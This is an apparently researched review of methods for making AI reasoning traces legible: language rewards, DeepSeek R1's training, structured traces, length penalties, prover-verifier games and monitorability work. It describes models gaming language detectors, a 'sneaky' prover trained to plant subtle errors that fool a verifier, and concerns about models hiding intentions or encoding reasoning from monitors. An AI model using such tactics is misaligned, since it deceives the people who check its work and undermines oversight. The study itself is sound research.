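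The averages leave out some of the hardest cases. GRPO can reinforce a language only if the model sometimes uses it, so Dobler and colleagues trained for the prompt's language only where at least 2.5% of the model's initial traces were in it. Even among the remaining combinations, one small Gemma model scored more than 10 points higher on easy mathematics when it reasoned in English, especially for Spanish, Thai and Swahili. The study compares two language rewards but does not include a version free to use any language, so it cannot show how much a consistency reward reduces performance compared with no such reward.

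For people who read English, keeping the trace in one language may not make the model less accurate. The models that Li and colleagues tested almost never switched languages on English prompts, and models tend to reason best in English. Keeping the trace in another language for people who read it does lower accuracy, most of all when that language is rare in the training data.

An automatic measure of language can also reward text that is hard to read. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes this problem in M-Thinker, a training method in which a language detector passes or fails the whole response. When a second reward from a stronger model encouraged good reasoning, the trained model often filled traces meant to be in Thai or another target language with Chinese and English words, using just enough of the target language to pass the detector.

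DeepSeek's word count is harder to exploit in this way because every foreign word lowers the score, but nonsense in the right language would still get the full score. Qi and colleagues also measured language with an automatic detector, so a 95% matching rate doesn't mean a speaker of the language could follow 95% of the traces.

According to *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026), the reward used to train the medical model CURE-Med weights correctness at 0.65, language consistency at 0.30 and format at 0.05, and enforces the language on the final answer. That helps a patient read the answer but does not by itself help anyone check the reasoning. *Show Your Work in Swahili* instead rewards reasoning that is similar to a reference solution in Swahili. This discourages nonsense but may also penalize a valid solution that uses a different method.

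A developer could avoid the loss of accuracy by letting the model reason in English and translating the trace for the reader. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) offers some support for this. When models were given traces to work from, they usually answered more questions correctly if a Swahili or Telugu trace had first been translated into English, although the content was meant to be the same. But a person checking a translated trace also depends on the translation, which could introduce an error or hide a gap in the original.

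### How DeepSeek taught R1 a readable style

R1's style came mainly from examples. In its last stage of reinforcement learning, a model trained on preferences scored only the final write-up for helpfulness, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Apart from the required tags and a check for harmful content, only the language reward depended on how R1 wrote its traces.

The examples for the cold start, the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, began as R1-Zero's responses to thousands of problems. DeepSeek filtered these responses and had them rewritten in a more natural style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3 also translated traces into the language of the question and turned each one into a short solution. It was instructed not to add any reasoning that wasn't in the trace.

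DeepSeek wanted the traces to begin by making sense of the problem, include reflection and checking, and be written in the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or use no pronoun, while R1 more often writes "I". Guo and colleagues say the main motive was to improve the product for users. A trace in this style can still contain an invalid step, and they warn that sounding human may earn it trust it doesn't deserve.

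After the first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 more reasoning samples from the partly trained model and again kept only correct, tidier responses. Its filter removed traces with long paragraphs but did not remove traces for their total length, so the mathematical samples still averaged more than 6,000 tokens. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples from other tasks, such as writing and factual questions.

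### The scores at each stage

DeepSeek published scores for R1-Zero, three intermediate models and the final R1. Dev1 is the base model fine-tuned on the cold-start examples, and Dev2 is Dev1 after reinforcement learning with the language reward. Dev3 is the base model fine-tuned on the 800,000 samples, and R1 is Dev3 after a second round of reinforcement learning.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
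|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

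Dev1 scored 59.0 on AIME, down from R1-Zero's 77.9. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of the cold-start set. Dev1 also had not yet been through any reinforcement learning, so the drop can't be attributed to readability alone. The base model scored 15.6 at the start of R1-Zero's training, so training on a few thousand readable examples took it most of the way to R1-Zero's level.

R1's final scores were slightly higher than R1-Zero's on AIME, by less than one of the 30 problems, and much higher in coding. They were 4.3 points lower on GPQA and 9.3 points lower on CNMO, a Chinese high-school olympiad. R1 did not fall behind on AIME as it did on CNMO, which suggests that a readable style does not damage mathematical reasoning in general.

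Language might explain the difference between the two contests. If DeepSeek posed the CNMO problems in Chinese, training would have kept R1's traces in Chinese, while R1-Zero could have switched to English. This explanation would fit Li and colleagues' result on MATH500, but their result on the Chinese entrance examination is evidence against it.

Other changes to the training make any such explanation uncertain. R1-Zero finished its training with a limit of 65,536 tokens per response, twice the limit in R1's first round of reinforcement learning. R1 was also trained for writing, conversation and safety. DeepSeek found that with too much training on the helpfulness reward, that reward rose while coding performance fell. It therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. Some of R1's losses could come from these goals, and some of its gains in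 coding surely come from the extra data.

DeepSeek also published no readability scores for the five models, so even if the accuracy figures isolated the effect of style, readers could not weigh any loss of accuracy against a measured gain in readability. A clean test would train two models from the same starting point on the same problems, with the same length limit, and change only the style of the examples.

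### Training for a structured trace

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReFIne*, came much closer to such a test. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to divide each response into six tagged parts:

1. a restatement of the problem
2. a list of the facts and conditions the solution will use
3. a plan
4. the reasoning itself, which refers back to the earlier parts
5. the final answer, with a brief justification
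6. a self-assessment with a confidence score from 0 to 10

In the example traces, a model that changes its approach must state what was wrong with the previous attempt. This could help a reader tell which attempts the model has abandoned. DeepSeek had chosen nearly the opposite style, preferring a conversational tone to technical formatting.

The models first learned the format from about 8,000 examples. They then trained with GRPO on 2,000 problems, most of which Qwen3-8B had failed to solve. The reward was

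R = 0.25 × (correctness + tags + references + confidence)

The correctness term is 1 for a right answer, and the tags term is 1 if every tag appears once and in order. The references term gives a third of a point for each of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that appears in the reasoning. The confidence term is 1 − (p − c)², where p is the stated confidence divided by 10, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

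The weights make form a large part of the score. A wrong answer with every tag and reference and a confidence of 0 scores 0.25 × (0 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.75. A right answer with proper tags and full confidence but no references also scores 0.75.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues trained ordinary versions of the same models on the same amount of data, with plain traces and a reward for correctness alone. They report that the structured models had similar accuracy on four benchmarks, from grade-school problems to AIME, and slightly better reasoning efficiency (1.16 times). This is better evidence than the R1 scores that a more orderly trace need not reduce accuracy, at least in small models. Bhambri and colleagues found lower accuracy in small models fine-tuned on the texts people liked best, but these results suggest that readable writing does not make such a loss inevitable.

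The evidence that the traces are easier to read is weaker. A language model, QwQ-32B, rather than people, compared pairs of traces, and it preferred the structured ones at every model size. Students in Lim and colleagues' experiment voted a similar format, Plan-and-Solve, the most helpful, but they located far fewer errors in it than in plain steps. A trace that looks well organized can still give readers more places to search for a mistake.

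In the smallest model, GRPO raised the share of AIME traces that mentioned the list of facts from 16% to 86%. But QwQ-32B rated 99% of the traces as relying only on the listed facts both before and after this training. The reward made the model name its sources more often, which may help a reader find them, but did not measurably change how it used them.

### Penalties for length

A length penalty is a reward that falls as the trace gets longer. Developers can combine it with a token budget, so that only tokens beyond the budget count. A simple version is

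R = c − λ × max(0, L − B) / 1,000

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length of the trace in tokens, B is the budget and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With B = 0, every token costs something. A budget stated only in the prompt had little effect on R1.

Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens, λ is 0.05, and a model solves a problem correctly three times.

| Trace | Tokens | Reward | Advantage under GRPO |
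|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out two steps the reader needs | 1,500 | 1.0 | 1.07 |
| Gives every step once | 4,000 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Gives every step, then rechecks them all three times | 8,000 | 0.7 | −1.34 |

The penalty discourages repetition, as intended, but it also favors the trace with missing steps over the complete one. A smaller λ would not help in this example. When every answer is right, the differences between rewards are all proportional to λ, so GRPO cancels λ when it divides by the standard deviation. The strength of the penalty matters only when some answers are wrong.

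The formula also affects how the model handles problems it can't solve. A failed 8,000-token attempt scores −0.3 and a quick wrong guess scores 0, so training would teach the model to give up early. A developer can prevent this by applying the penalty only to right answers, much as Dobler and colleagues give their language reward only when the answer is right.

A length penalty should reduce accuracy more on hard problems than on easy ones. Nearly half of R1's tokens on grade-school mathematics were unnecessary, so a penalty can remove a lot of waste there. Hard problems leave less to cut. R1-Zero's accuracy rose when DeepSeek doubled its length limit, and Marjanović and colleagues found that training a model to write shorter traces made it somewhat less accurate. The structured models in *ReFIne* wrote slightly more efficient traces without losing accuracy, but their training did not include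 a length penalty.

### Whether shorter traces are easier to check

Halving a 6,094-token trace would save a reader nine or ten minutes at the reading speed assumed earlier. If the removed half consisted of repeated confirmations, the reader would lose almost no information.

When a shorter trace omits a step, a reader may need more time to reconstruct the step than it would have taken to read. This may be a real problem, since short traces were generally less useful to the small models in Roytburg and colleagues' study. But that study did not test the effect of a length penalty, and people may need fewer steps than a 1-billion-parameter model.

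A shorter trace helps a checker only if it keeps the steps the answer depends on. A fair test of length penalties would therefore measure coverage of those steps as well as accuracy, and time people as they look for errors in the long and short versions.

Another approach, suggested by DeepSeek's cold-start data, is to let the trace stay long and have the model write a short solution from it for the reader. This doesn't limit how much the model reasons, but the short solution can hide a gap, as in the competition problem from DeepSeek's training data. Developers can reward the model for writing solutions that are easy to check, though this can also reduce accuracy, a loss known as the legibility tax.

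## Training models to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Rewards for language, layout or length depend on features that a program can count. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried a reward closer to what a reader needs. They trained a model to write solutions that a much weaker model could judge correctly, then tested whether people could too.

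The researchers did this work at OpenAI before the company released its first reasoning model. Their models wrote a single short solution, which served as both the working and the explanation. They define "legibility" as a checker accepting correct solutions and rejecting similar-looking incorrect ones.

### The prover and the verifier

The idea comes from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). In these games, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier of an answer, whether or not the answer is right. The prover's messages help the verifier only to the extent that the verifier can check them.

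Kirchner and colleagues took both players from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. They wanted the pair to meet two conditions:

- *Completeness:* the prover, when trying to help, always writes a correct solution, and the verifier accepts it.
- *Soundness:* the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

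They prove that a stable outcome of an idealized version of the game meets both conditions. In that version, the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover makes the best possible response. The proof assumes the prover can produce any solution. Real models meet the conditions only approximately, and nothing guarantees that training will reach a stable outcome.

The problems were grade-school math problems with known answers, including about 100,000 that ChatGPT generated. The prover trained on half of them and the verifier on the other half. Each round had three stages.

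1. *Train the verifier.* The verifier scores pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect. If it gives the correct one a score of V₁ and the incorrect one V₂, training increases 1 / (1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂)), the estimated probability that the first is the correct one. At the start, all the solutions come from the original prover.
2. *Train the prover.* A prompt puts the prover in one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it has to solve the problem and explain every step. In the sneaky role, it has to slip in a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid. Reinforcement learning rewards it for convincing the verifier in either role.
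3. *Start again.* Both models return to their original parameters. The new sneaky solutions join the verifier's training data, so the tricks that worked in one round tend to fail in the next.

### The reward rules

A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the known one, and the verifier learns from these same labels. The game therefore does not directly penalize a solution that reaches the right answer through errors that cancel out.

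The reward that worked best is based on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role. If V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ for a solution that suits the role and −V′ for one that doesn't. Correct solutions suit the helpful role, and incorrect solutions suit the sneaky role.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, under which a solution that suits the role gets the verifier's raw score and any other solution gets −2. The table shows the results of both rules for four solutions whose average score is zero.

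| Solution | Verifier's score | Main rule, helpful | Main rule, sneaky | Strict rule, helpful | Strict rule, sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing | 1.4 | 1.4 | −1.4 | 1.4 | −2 |
| Incorrect, convincing | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −2 | 0.6 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.4 | −1 | −1 | −0.4 | −2 |
| Incorrect, unconvincing | −1.6 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.6 |

Under the main reward rule, a helpful prover earns less for a correct but unconvincing solution (−1) than for an incorrect but convincing one (−0.6). This violates the proof's assumption that any solution that fits the prover's role earns more than any that doesn't. The strict rule satisfies the assumption but worked less well in practice.

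Kirchner and colleagues think the strict rule failed because the two roles quickly developed different writing styles, which let a verifier predict correctness from style without checking the mathematics. To test this, they trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. Under the main rule, it guessed almost perfectly in early rounds but did little better than chance in the last. Under the strict rule, it could easily tell the roles apart in every round.

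### How the solutions changed

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover gets Shawna's age right but then writes that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15, and then correctly calculates that 5 × 15 = 75. A reader who checks only the arithmetic would accept the later solution.

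GPT-4 scored the validity of small portions of the sneaky solutions. Over the rounds, the average score rose while the lowest stayed very low, as one would expect if the prover was learning to confine the error to one place. Not every late solution was subtle, however. The verifier, a small model, gave a high score to one from the third round in which November has 11 days, a mistake that hardly any person would miss.

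The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to deceive the verifiers, and these provers needed more training steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. The researchers acknowledge that these attacks were far from exhaustive.

The size of the verifier also mattered. When the verifier had about a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak, repetitive solutions. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they do not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

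### The 45-second test

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same starting model by rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, they became largely unintelligible, though they still reached the right answers.

They then had 75 people judge solutions from the starting model, from two stages of the correctness-only training, and from the helpful prover after successive rounds of the game. The reviewers had 45 seconds to decide whether each whole solution was valid, and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. If time ran out, they had to guess. Each saw roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each model, so guessing would have been right about half the time. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments.

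Reviewers were less accurate on solutions from the correctness-only model than on those from the starting model, and they took longer to reach a correct verdict. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the company's summary of the work, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. Accuracy fell most on problems the model could not solve reliably, where users most need to check the solution.

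Reviewers judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly from round to round. By the end, they did about as well as with the starting model's solutions. The game therefore made the model more accurate but left its solutions only about as easy to judge as they were before reinforcement learning.

The study by Kirchner and colleagues is some of the best evidence that outcome rewards can make a model's writing harder for people to check, because it measured the reviewers' mistakes. DeepSeek gave only an impression of how readable R1-Zero's traces were.

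The 45-second time limit makes the cause uncertain. Students in Zhou and colleagues' study averaged over a minute on a short plain solution, so 45 seconds is tight even for a clear one. A solution that works through the problem several times may be too long to check in that time, however clear it is. Reviewers saw solutions from two stages of training, one of them at 7,000 steps. At 8,000 steps, the correctness-only model's accuracy dropped sharply because its solutions were hitting the length limit. Without a time limit, the difference might have been smaller.

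The choice of problems may also have affected the comparison. In each round, the researchers dropped about a third of the problems because a model's 128 attempts were either all correct or all incorrect. A more accurate model solves more of the easy problems on all 128 attempts, so the problems left for its test may be harder to judge.

The evidence that sneaky solutions fool people is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten reviewers had a minute per solution. Their accuracy fell in later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over about a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. The same pilot included solutions from a prover whose only reward was the verifier's score. Training this prover made the verifier somewhat harder to fool, but reviewers' accuracy did not change significantly.

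### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the correctness-only model, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*. OpenAI states that training with the game improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model. Together, these figures imply that the starting model scored about 40%.

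Some of the loss in accuracy may come from how the researchers ran the game. One model played both the helpful prover and the prover trained to give wrong answers. Its accuracy in the helpful role tended to fall at the end of each round, possibly because the same parameters were learning both roles. The main reward also penalizes correct solutions to which the verifier gives low scores.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that they may have overestimated the tax, because their prover had to find the answer and justify it in the same text. A model that could first work in private might lose little or no accuracy. They also note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but more legible, although they know of no principled way to choose when to stop.

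The estimate comes from one set of easy problems and from models that are several generations old. Solutions to these problems take a few lines, so the human test gives little evidence of how people would cope with a trace of 6,000 tokens.

### What has followed

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) later generalized the game to several provers and verifiers that exchange messages. A verifier could then question a doubtful step or judge a contest between two provers.

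DeepSeek applied a related method to mathematical proofs, which it had left out of R1-Zero's training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) alternates between training a model to verify proofs and using that model to train a proof writer. A second check removes many of the verifier's unfounded objections. The training rewards the argument as well as the answer, but it aims for correct proofs and does not use a deliberately weak verifier, so a proof that passes could still be too difficult for most readers.

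Existing reward models, which score responses during training, would not be a substitute for the weak verifier. Roytburg and colleagues compared traces that all reached correct answers and found almost no correlation (−0.09 to 0.02) between the reward models' scores and how much a trace helped a weaker model. They suggest directly rewarding traces that help a weaker model, but have not tried it.

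### A separate translator

Kim and Lee followed the suggestion to separate the search for an answer from its justification. They train a *solver* for correctness alone, then freeze it. Given the problem and the solver's solution, a *translator* rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. They call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. This is a much weaker requirement than the usual meaning of faithfulness, because the translator may replace all of the solver's reasoning.

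They also change the definition of completeness, which in the original game required the prover to be right about every problem. In their version, the verifier only has to accept the translations whose answers are correct, so a system can get some problems wrong and still be checkable on the rest.

The game again includes a sneaky translator, which has the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. For each problem, Kim and Lee standardize the verifier scores of several translations by the same translator to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If v′ is the standardized score, the honest translator's reward is as follows.

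| What the translation does | Solver was right | Solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the solver's answer, v′ above 0 | v′ | −v′ |
| Keeps the solver's answer, v′ of 0 or less | −2 | −2 |
| Changes the answer | −2 | −2 |

The sneaky translator earns v′ if its answer is wrong and v′ is above 0, and −2 otherwise.

The minus sign in the last column means the honest translator is not rewarded for making the solver's mistakes persuasive. It must not correct them either. When the solver is wrong, the translator's least bad option is to keep the solver's answer and be barely more convincing than average.

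Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat as both the solver and the translator, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 as the verifier. They trained on grade-school problems and tested on 1,024 others.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 9.6% |
| Solver after training for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator's answers matched the solver's 99.8% of the time, which almost eliminated the legibility tax, but the prompt nearly guarantees this match. The result mainly shows that the translator can copy a number, and it does not show that the translations justify the answers.

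The advantage of a translator is probably smaller than the ordinary game's 22.3% accuracy suggests. Kim and Lee's version of the game differed from the original in its models, training algorithm and loss function, and they stopped it at the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. Its prover also could not reason before writing its solution, which they acknowledge could have been another main cause of the low accuracy. A fair comparison would let that prover reason before it writes.

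Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations. They print sample outputs and observe that the translations become shorter and more structured over the rounds. One sample gives reason to doubt that these changes make the translations easier to check. The problem is to find how many books a library lends over two days if it lends 42 on the first and three times as many on the second. Before training, the translator writes 3 × 42 = 126, then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it states the 42, calculates the 126, and gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

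The sneaky translator's final version contains the same two numbers and gives the answer as 126. The correct and incorrect solutions therefore differ only in their last line, and a reader has to do the missing addition to tell which is right. Anyone can do that here, but on a harder problem the missing step could be the one the reader needed most.

A verifier that can solve the problem itself could ignore the reasoning and accept a solution only if its answer is right. It would satisfy the definitions of completeness and soundness even if every solution were just a number. The game therefore requires written steps only when the verifier can't solve the problem without them. Kim and Lee's verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the translator, and it may have been able to do the addition itself. They also tried a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters, but the translations were little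 easier to read.

### Whether the trace itself should be readable

Bhambri and colleagues recommend a similar separation for reasoning models, in which the trace serves only accuracy and users get a separate explanation. They cite gpt-oss, which produces both a trace and a summary for people. Kirchner and colleagues also prefer a translator, partly because training pressure on the trace might teach a model to hide its intentions.

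Others want to keep the trace itself readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper about safety monitoring, warns that scaling up outcome-based reinforcement learning may remove the incentive to write legibly. But it also warns that remedies such as training a model to write shorter traces, use valid steps or follow a certain style might make the traces a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. R1's language-consistency reward is a mild form of such training.

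Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, argue that developers should train for informative traces anyway, but without rewarding the approval of any particular monitor. They reward a trace for how much it helps to predict the output that follows. For one problem, they sample n traces z₁, …, zₙ with their outputs o₁, …, oₙ, and give trace i the reward

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log p(oᵢ | zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σ p(oᵢ | zₖ))]

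Here |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens, and p(oᵢ | zₖ) is the probability that the model gives output i after the problem and trace k. Suppose there are two traces and the output is a single token. If that token has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.9/0.5), about 0.59. If the probability is 0.9 after both, the reward is 0, because the output's probability does not depend on the trace.

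A model could earn this reward by writing in a code that only it understands. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by limiting how far training can change the output that follows a given trace, which makes it harder for the model to give words new meanings.

To measure how a length penalty affects coverage, Anwar and colleagues penalized the length of gpt-oss-120b's traces for 200 training steps, then had another model score the traces on Emmons and colleagues' scales for readability and coverage. The combined score (the square root of the product of the two) fell from 3.794 to 3.480 on graduate-level science questions. Training with the new reward recovered 56.3% of that drop, raising the score to about 3.66, while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On AIME problems, it recovered only 23.6% of the drop. They report that accuracy on AIME and on a broad test of knowledge stayed the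 same or improved.

A developer may therefore be able to make the trace more legible without making the model less accurate. But the legibility scores rose or fell only slightly on a four-point scale, and a language model assigned them. Nobody has tested whether people find more errors in the improved traces.

A complete and valid write-up is better than a long trace for checking whether an answer is right. R1 spent at least 20 cycles on the seating problem, but a sufficient write-up is short. The three friends form one block, which can sit around the table with the other five people in 5! = 120 ways, and the friends can be ordered within the block in 3! = 6 ways, so there are 120 × 6 = 720 arrangements. A reader can confirm the answer by following this argument, without seeing the discarded attempts at 240 and 480.

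A summary of the same trace might state that R1 treated the friends as a block, considered an alternative and confirmed 720. That is accurate, but it gives the reader nothing to check because it leaves out the calculations that lead to 720. Including them wouldn't make the summary too long, since the full argument would fit within the 100-word limit that Bhambri and colleagues set for their summaries.

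Another risk of explanations is that a model told that a wrong answer is correct would try to justify it. Bhambri and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini that the question had been answered correctly and asked for the reasoning behind the answer. This was true of their data because they had removed R1's wrong answers, but in ordinary use nobody knows whether the answer is right. A useful write-up has to let a reader discover when the answer is wrong, which is the purpose of the sneaky role in training the verifier.

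Neither kind of text shows how the model reached its answer. Kim and Lee's translator played no part in finding the answer. A raw trace is closer to the process, but *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work in which models kept reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) warns that a trace that reads like careful deliberation can give users unwarranted confidence. Like the unfaithful pencil trace, these objections matter more for monitoring a model than for checking a proof.

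Many answers have no proof, however, and for these the trace may contain evidence that a write-up would leave out. For example, R1's trace about the New York Yankees first marks a statistic as doubtful and then treats it as fact. A write-up would probably include only the confident version. It would have to mark the number as a guess to be as useful as the trace, and neither Kirchner and colleagues nor Kim and Lee directly rewarded their models for marking guesses.
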